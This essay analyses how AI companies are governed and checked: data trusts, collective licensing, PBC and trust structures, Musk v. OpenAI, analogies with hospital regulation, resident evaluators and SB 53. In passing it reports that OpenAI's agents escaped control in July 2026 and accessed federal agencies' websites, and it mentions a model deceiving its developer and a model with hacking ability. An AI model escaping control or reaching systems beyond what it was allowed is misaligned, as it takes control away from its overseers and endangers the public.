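One person's data has a tiny effect on a language model. The model's prediction error falls slowly as its training data grows, roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −0.1, where *n* is the amount of data. OpenAI researchers reported an exponent close to this in 2020. Removing a share *f* of the data therefore multiplies the error by roughly (1 − *f*) to the power −0.1.

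| Share of the data withdrawn | Increase in the model's error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 26% |

If ten million people supplied equal amounts of data, one person's withdrawal would raise the error by about one part in a hundred million. The market price of one person's data can also be small. In 2024 Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit, a discussion site, about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Reddit, which kept the money, then had about 73 million daily users, so the deal was worth roughly 82 cents a year for each of them.

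Users could also give their data to a rival instead of withholding it, which would help the rival far more than it would hurt the original company. By the formula, a rival with a fifth of the data would have an error only 17% higher than a company with all of it. In 2021 the computer scientists Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht simulated this tactic for systems such as movie recommendations. In some cases, a small competitor that received data from 20% of a company's users got 80% of the way to the company's performance. A trust might therefore gain more by promising its data to a careful developer than by threatening to withhold it from a careless one. The careful developer would still need money for computers, which a trust could not supply.

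Developers can also buy data from publishers or have one model write exercises for another. Model-generated data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Medical records are harder to replace because a model cannot generate evidence of how blood sugar changed in real patients taking a new drug.

### Health records

The formula assumes that one person's data can stand in for another's. But if a cooperative holds most of the records of people with a rare disease and withholds them, a developer cannot replace them with more web pages. Most health records are also private, so a developer cannot collect them from the internet.

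Patients in England showed in 2021 that they could affect a large project by refusing in large numbers to share their data. The government planned to make family doctors' records of about 55 million people available for planning and research. More than a million people opted out in June alone, and the government postponed the plan. Those people were only about 2% of patients, and they had no trust or cooperative to coordinate them. But the government needed public confidence, and a private developer buying anonymous records might care less about it.

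Genetic data also seems to be worth more than online posts. When the DNA-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a nonprofit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought it for $305 million. That was roughly $20 for each of its 15 million or so customers, although the price included the laboratory business and the brand. After the bankruptcy, about 1.9 million customers individually asked the company to delete their data, but customers had no vote on the buyer, as members of a cooperative could have had.

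Patients seldom control the only copy of their health records. A hospital holds the original, and American law lets it share records without the patients' permission once it has removed identifying details. A cooperative can collect its members' own copies, but a developer that finds the cooperative's terms too strict can ask the hospital for the records instead. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus would also allow some use of sensitive data, including health data, in building AI systems. The Council has added safeguards to that exception.

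An organization is in the strongest position when it holds data nobody else has. UK Biobank, a British charity, has followed 500,000 volunteers since the late 2000s and holds their genetic data, scans and medical histories. Researchers must apply for access, work mostly on its own platform and return their findings. It can enforce these rules because a scientist who breaks them may lose access to a collection that would take decades to rebuild. The volunteers can withdraw but do not elect the board, so UK Biobank is closer to an ordinary charity than to a cooperative.

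### Licensing text together

Writers have a stronger legal right than most chatbot users because copyright lets them object to copying. Music copyright owners have used collective licensing for more than a century. An organization licenses thousands of works at a set price, so a café can play songs without contacting every composer. The organization collects the fees and divides them among the owners.

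Several groups extended collective licensing to AI training in 2025. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which belongs to authors' and publishers' societies, announced in April that it was developing a license for training generative AI, meant for writers and publishers too small to negotiate their own deals. In September an American nonprofit, the RSL Collective, launched with support from Reddit, Yahoo and the online publisher Medium. Websites that join can attach terms that a developer's software can read, such as a price for each time a model uses a page. When the collective launched, no major AI company had publicly agreed to pay.

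The largest payment that year came from a lawsuit, in which Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. That was more than a quarter of its yearly revenue at the time, but about eight days' revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

The authors' bargaining power came from how Anthropic had obtained the books. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no license, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, a developer could buy 500,000 books at $20 each for $10 million and owe the authors nothing more. Another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, thought training would often be unlawful if it flooded the market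 with competing works. If higher courts agree with Alsup, American writers will struggle to charge much more than the price of a copy. A collective license would then mainly offer convenience, or access to text that is not on sale.

Some contracts have also limited what a model can do with a text. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 a book for three years, with half going to the author. According to messages an author made public, the deal limited how many consecutive words of a book the model could reproduce.

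### Conditions on an input

Data trusts and cooperatives govern data that a company uses, not the company itself. Trustees cannot appoint its directors, see its safety tests or stop a release. If an attacker uses a model to break into a power grid, the model probably learned what it needed from public code and security manuals, so withholding 50,000 people's glucose readings would not have prevented the attack.

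The trustees owe their loyalty to the members, and that loyalty protects people outside the trust no more than a nonprofit's loyalty to its customers does. A high-paying developer with poor safety practices could be the right choice for the members. A trust whose terms set wider duties would need members willing to accept less money or a less useful service.

Defenders of these bodies can reply that a supplier sometimes has far more power over a company than its formal rights give it, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. A health cooperative could sell access on condition that the developer test its model on women and older patients, publish the results, keep the model away from insurers that set prices, and admit an outside auditor. The cooperative could enforce these conditions on the company's conduct as a contract.

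A data cooperative can influence an AI company by withholding data only while the company still needs that data. An AI company needs computers constantly, so a computing supplier can put pressure on it by cutting off service, but it needs an archive of old records only once. A cooperative therefore has more influence if its data goes out of date, like news or records of the current flu season, and if it delivers the data monthly instead of selling the whole archive at the start.

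The variety of trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence want could also weaken members' bargaining power. If ten trusts hold similar data, a developer can buy from the one with the fewest conditions. The trusts could agree on common terms, but competition law may treat this as a cartel. American farmers have had an exemption for selling together since 1922, but chatbot users have none. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the law might have to bind all trusts on some matters, such as a duty to share certain health data. Legislators could likewise require an outside audit in every contract for AI training, so that no trust could win business by dropping it.

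## Who can enforce the mission

A data cooperative can sue a developer that breaks its contract, but nobody has such a simple remedy against a developer that neglects its mission. Lévesque's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that one is needed. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, published the comparison in November 2026. Lévesque compared each company's legal structure with what the company had done. OpenAI has changed form twice, so she could also compare that company at different times.

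Her finding that financial interests prevailed at all three is good evidence that an unusual structure does not guarantee unusual conduct. It cannot show that the structures had no effect, because if Anthropic's trustees had quietly discouraged a deal, the public would not know. OpenAI's history is also hard to interpret because it changed its structure to attract investors, so its need for money may explain both the new structure and its later commercial choices.

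Other graders do find differences. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade and led five of the six categories, while OpenAI led on risk assessment. But Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, was also in the top three. The comparison is also partly circular, because Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) includes legal structure among the things to assess. No company scored above C+, and the evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Those four have very different owners, which fits Lévesque's conclusion.

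### Attorneys general, shareholders and trustees

An attorney general can sue the directors of a charity, which gives California and Delaware some power over the OpenAI Foundation and, through the 2025 agreement, over parts of the company. No charity controls Anthropic. An attorney general could sue it for deceiving customers, as with any business, but has no charitable purpose to enforce. The public also has less information about Anthropic because, as Willison (2026) points out, a PBC does not file the yearly public tax documents that a nonprofit must.

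Even where the law is on their side, these officials have too few staff. A 2016 survey by Columbia University and the Urban Institute found the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff supervising charities across all US states, which together have more than a million nonprofits.

Shareholders of a Delaware PBC can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth $25 billion, so hardly anyone qualifies except the Foundation, Microsoft and the largest investors. Anthropic's listing cut the required holding from about $40 billion to $2 million, or roughly 18,000 shares at the opening price, which a small pension fund could afford.

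Winning would be much harder, because directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and choose something a sensible person could approve. They owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help. A shareholder could also use the same right to complain that the company had given the public too much weight. American courts have decided hardly any cases of this kind.

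A company can also drop the duty. Since 2020, Delaware has let a PBC become an ordinary company by a simple majority vote unless its charter requires more. Musk's xAI began as a PBC in Nevada in 2023, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up the status by May 2024. Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a PBC when they requested an injunction against OpenAI after May 2024.

Even a duty that nobody enforces protects directors who want to turn down money, though it does little to make reluctant directors act. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* is therefore too sweeping when it calls the AI companies' use of the form "ethics-washing".

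Trustees can replace directors without going to court, but someone must be able to hold the trustees to their own duties. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce its trust, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. The people the trust might have to restrain can therefore sue the trustees, while the public has no such right.

Lévesque expects a stock market listing to weaken a company's incentive to put its mission first but give campaigners new tools. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announced her report, mentions shareholder activism and the disclosure rules for public companies. If a listed company misleads investors about its safety tests, they can sue over the fall in the share price. That suit would compensate the investors for their own losses but give nothing to a town harmed by the model.

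### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors usually cannot sue over how a charity uses their money unless they attached conditions to the gift. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a contract has little say in what the charity does.

Elon Musk tested this rule when he sued in federal court in August 2024. He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, according to the figure used at trial. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaking that trust by building a for-profit business for their own gain.

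Musk had no written contract, only emails. In one from September 2017, he refused to give more money until OpenAI committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Other evidence suggested that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit himself. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up" and declined to stop the restructuring (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

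Her order still mattered for donors because she accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that Musk could sue as a settlor, the person who creates a trust. She cited a modern trend in that direction. She was stricter about his claim that OpenAI's directors had dealt with companies in which they had a financial interest. Under California law, only the attorney general, the charity, its current directors, officers and members, or someone the attorney general authorizes can bring such a claim. Musk had left OpenAI, and the attorney general had not answered his request for permission.

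In January 2026 the judge sent the main claim to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she rejected the argument that Musk had lost his right to sue by donating through an intermediary.

The trial lasted three weeks. Musk wanted up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations came without conditions, that he had demanded control of the company, and that he sued only after founding a competitor.

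On 18 May the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The time limit for breach of a charitable trust was three years, so his claim had to have arisen in August 2021 or later. OpenAI argued he should have acted when it created the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

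The jurors found the claims late and, as the verdict form required, stopped there, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and said there was substantial evidence for it. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

Musk's appeal had not begun by the autumn, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the court record. He had asked for a separate final judgment, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended, but the judge had not entered one. His antitrust claims are still open, and in July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate, as MLex (2026) reported. The appeal in the news that month was in a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking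 trade secrets.

The outcome leaves donors in a difficult position, because they may have no harm to show if they sue as soon as a charity creates a business, and may miss the deadline if they wait for the harm. Few people could pay for a trial like this, and those who can may well have a rival business to promote. Attorneys general have longer to sue. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so Rob Bonta could in principle have challenged the 2019 structure until 2029, but he chose to negotiate.

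### What every hospital answers to

Regulators enforce standards at American hospitals, so patients do not depend on donors or trustees to do it. A county hospital, a Catholic charity and a for-profit chain all need a state license, and their doctors and nurses need licenses of their own. To receive Medicare payments, every hospital must also meet federal conditions on matters such as infection control and nursing. State inspectors check compliance, or the hospital pays an approved accreditor to do so. The largest accreditor, the Joint Commission, is itself a nonprofit.

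Withholding Medicare payments is the strongest sanction, because few hospitals could survive without them. In early 2024, after patients had died at the Mission hospital in Asheville, federal officials found that it was putting patients in immediate jeopardy and threatened to stop paying it. The hospital produced a plan of correction within weeks, while the attorney general's lawsuit over the sale contract had barely started.

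Patients can also sue for negligence, although many states protected charitable hospitals from such suits until courts began dropping the rule in the 1940s. Few injured patients sue, however. David Studdert and colleagues reported in 2000 that 97% of those injured by negligence in Utah and Colorado did not.

Some duties protect people other than the patient. Doctors and laboratories must report diseases such as measles and tuberculosis to health officials whether or not the patient agrees. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, California's highest court held that a therapist who believes a patient will attack someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Health care needs rules like these because a ban on distributing profits does little to protect strangers. But the rules work only if people follow them. In 2012 federal inspectors estimated that hospitals' internal reporting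 systems had recorded only about 14% of the harm done to Medicare patients.

### Whether accreditation improves care

The best experiment comes from South Africa, where researchers randomly assigned 20 public hospitals in KwaZulu-Natal either to enter an accreditation program or to wait. Over about two years, the hospitals in the program went from meeting an average of 38% of the standards to 76%, while the others barely changed. But of eight measures of quality, only nurses' opinion of the care clearly improved. Hospitals can evidently meet far more of an accreditor's standards without treating patients much better.

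American results are similar. A 2018 BMJ study by Miranda Lam and colleagues compared about 4,400 hospitals. Among Medicare patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals reviewed by state inspectors instead, a difference that was not statistically significant by the study's threshold. Death rates after surgery were the same. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions and slightly worse ratings from patients. Because both groups were inspected, the study shows only that private accreditors did about as well as the state, not what would happen without inspection.

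In a 2017 study of unannounced inspections at nearly 2,000 hospitals, Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. At major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. These differences are small, but the buildings, equipment and owners were the same in both periods. Staff seem to have taken more care only while inspectors were there.

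Accreditors also hesitate to use their main power, which is to withdraw accreditation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 hospitals had kept their accreditation in 2014 while breaking Medicare's safety rules. An accreditor that depends on hospitals' fees has a reason to be lenient.

### Evaluators, incident reports and early access

If an inspection's effect fades when the inspector leaves, one remedy is to keep the inspector in place. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, including METR, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication,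 according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners. Those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away, but METR is there because Anthropic invited it. A critical report could embarrass the company, but no license or payment depends on it, whereas a hospital's income depends on meeting Medicare's conditions.

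| Health care | Nearest AI counterpart in 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| State license | Government access to models before release | Voluntary on paper, with no public standard to meet |
| Accreditation | Resident outside evaluators | No payment depends on the result |
| Reports of disease and harm | Incident reports under state law | Narrow definitions and small fines |
| Malpractice suits | Suits over deaths and injuries | Courts have yet to settle what care a developer owes |

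California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might not have qualified. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

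At the federal level, AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. He notes that days before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed two federal agencies' websites in the middle of the year, including that of the SEC, which regulates the stock market.

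Officials have nonetheless influenced releases. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of its hacking ability. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that no law gave the White House that power and quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calling the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A June executive order then asked companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

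This government power may be the strongest outside check on AI companies so far, and it applies whatever their form of ownership. But a hospital can read the conditions for its license and appeal if the license is taken away, whereas an AI company has to guess what officials want. The government can also use the power to punish a company that officials dislike.

Private lawsuits are also increasing. Fortune (2026) mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of contributing to self-harm and violence. Like malpractice cases, these lawsuits are a good fit for harms with an identifiable victim and a record of what was said.

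### Treating technology companies like doctors

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some technology companies should owe their users the kind of duty doctors and lawyers owe. The law requires doctors to be careful, discreet and loyal because patients confide in them and depend on their judgment. Balkin thought people were in much the same position with companies that collect their data. A company under such a duty could not use a depressed user's messages to sell her something harmful.

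Balkin was also looking for a way around the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech. States can forbid lawyers to reveal their clients' secrets because the two have a relationship of trust, and he wanted courts to treat rules for technology companies the same way. The First Amendment is now at issue in a lawsuit by Musk's AI company, renamed SpaceXAI, against a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the case has gone to an appeals court. A broad ruling for the company could endanger other disclosure laws, including SB 53, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

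Lina Khan, who later led the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia University criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that an advertising company earns more when users stay longer and reveal more. Doctors' incomes do not routinely depend on a similar conflict with their patients' interests. Khan and Pozen also thought the proposal was too vague to enforce and feared it would distract lawmakers from the power of dominant companies and from harm to society at large.

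Balkin replied in 2020 that directors have to obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute creating duties to users would settle the conflict. He is right that the law comes first. A for-profit hospital's shareholders, for example, cannot demand that its doctors sell patients' secrets. But Khan and Pozen's point about incentives still holds, because a company will probably test the limits of a vague duty if it has a strong financial reason to. Their objection is weaker for a chatbot paid for by subscription than for one that carries advertising.

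Doctors also risk their careers, because a medical board can revoke their licenses. A company that breached its duty to users would usually pay damages and stay in business.

A duty to users would not protect a city whose water supply an attacker shuts down with a chatbot's help. In *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017), Balkin accepted that a duty to users leaves other people unprotected and added a duty to the public. Under it, companies that run powerful algorithms must not shift the harms onto others, much as a factory must not pollute its neighbors' air. This answers part of Khan and Pozen's complaint, but the added duty is closer to environmental law, which needs inspectors and limits on what a company may release, than to a doctor's loyalty to a patient.

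### Whether outside rules make ownership unimportant

If licenses, inspections and lawsuits bind every hospital, it may not matter much who owns one. The earlier example of skimping to save money helps to test this. The owner of a business skimped whenever the saving was more than $6, and the nonprofit manager whenever it was more than $12, so both skimp if the saving is $20. If the organization also has a one-in-five chance of being caught and paying a $50 fine out of the saving, the fine costs it $10 on average.

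| Average cost of the fine | Saving left | Who skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $20 | Both |
| $10 | $10 | The owner only |
| $15 | $5 | Neither |

A strict enough rule makes ownership unimportant, but a moderate one can make it matter more by reducing the temptation to a level that the nonprofit manager resists and the owner does not.

Hospitals seem to be in this middle position. Medicare's conditions applied to every hospital that McHugh and colleagues studied, but the for-profits still did worse on deaths and staffing. A more exact rule can do more. California limits each nurse on an ordinary medical or surgical ward to five patients, whoever owns the hospital. Linda Aiken and colleagues found in 2010 that California nurses on these wards had about two fewer patients each than their counterparts in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Regulators could write that rule because they knew to count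 patients per nurse.

AI regulators are much less sure what to measure, which is the best argument for caring who controls the company. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI companies keep most of the data on how people use their models to themselves, partly because disclosing it could expose them to lawsuits. It suggests legal protection for companies that open these records to researchers. Until companies share this data, directors and trustees can learn things that officials cannot, and can act on a worrying test result that would not persuade a judge.

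A draft federal bill that Anthropic reportedly circulated would set a high legal bar for government intervention, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. The government could halt training only by proving an imminent risk of catastrophe to a single federal court in Washington, which would not defer to the regulator's judgment. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also prevent states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin is a critic working from a leaked text, and he acknowledges that the White House would keep other tools, such as export controls. If his description is accurate, Anthropic wanted to limit outside oversight even though its internal oversight is among the most elaborate of any AI company.

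Insiders who know more than the regulator can use that knowledge only if they are willing to act. OpenAI's staff noticed early signs of the July escape and saw no need to step in. Insiders may hold back because they own shares, fear for their jobs or have become used to a risk. Trustees without shares are freer to act, but most of what they know comes from managers.

Resident evaluators could narrow that gap if they also reported to people other than the managers who let them in. Anthropic's trustees could receive METR's findings unredacted, and OpenAI's safety committee could receive unredacted findings from its four assessors. A law could also require evaluators to report serious dangers to a public agency, as laboratories must report measles cases, so that a company could not prevent disclosure by ending the contract.
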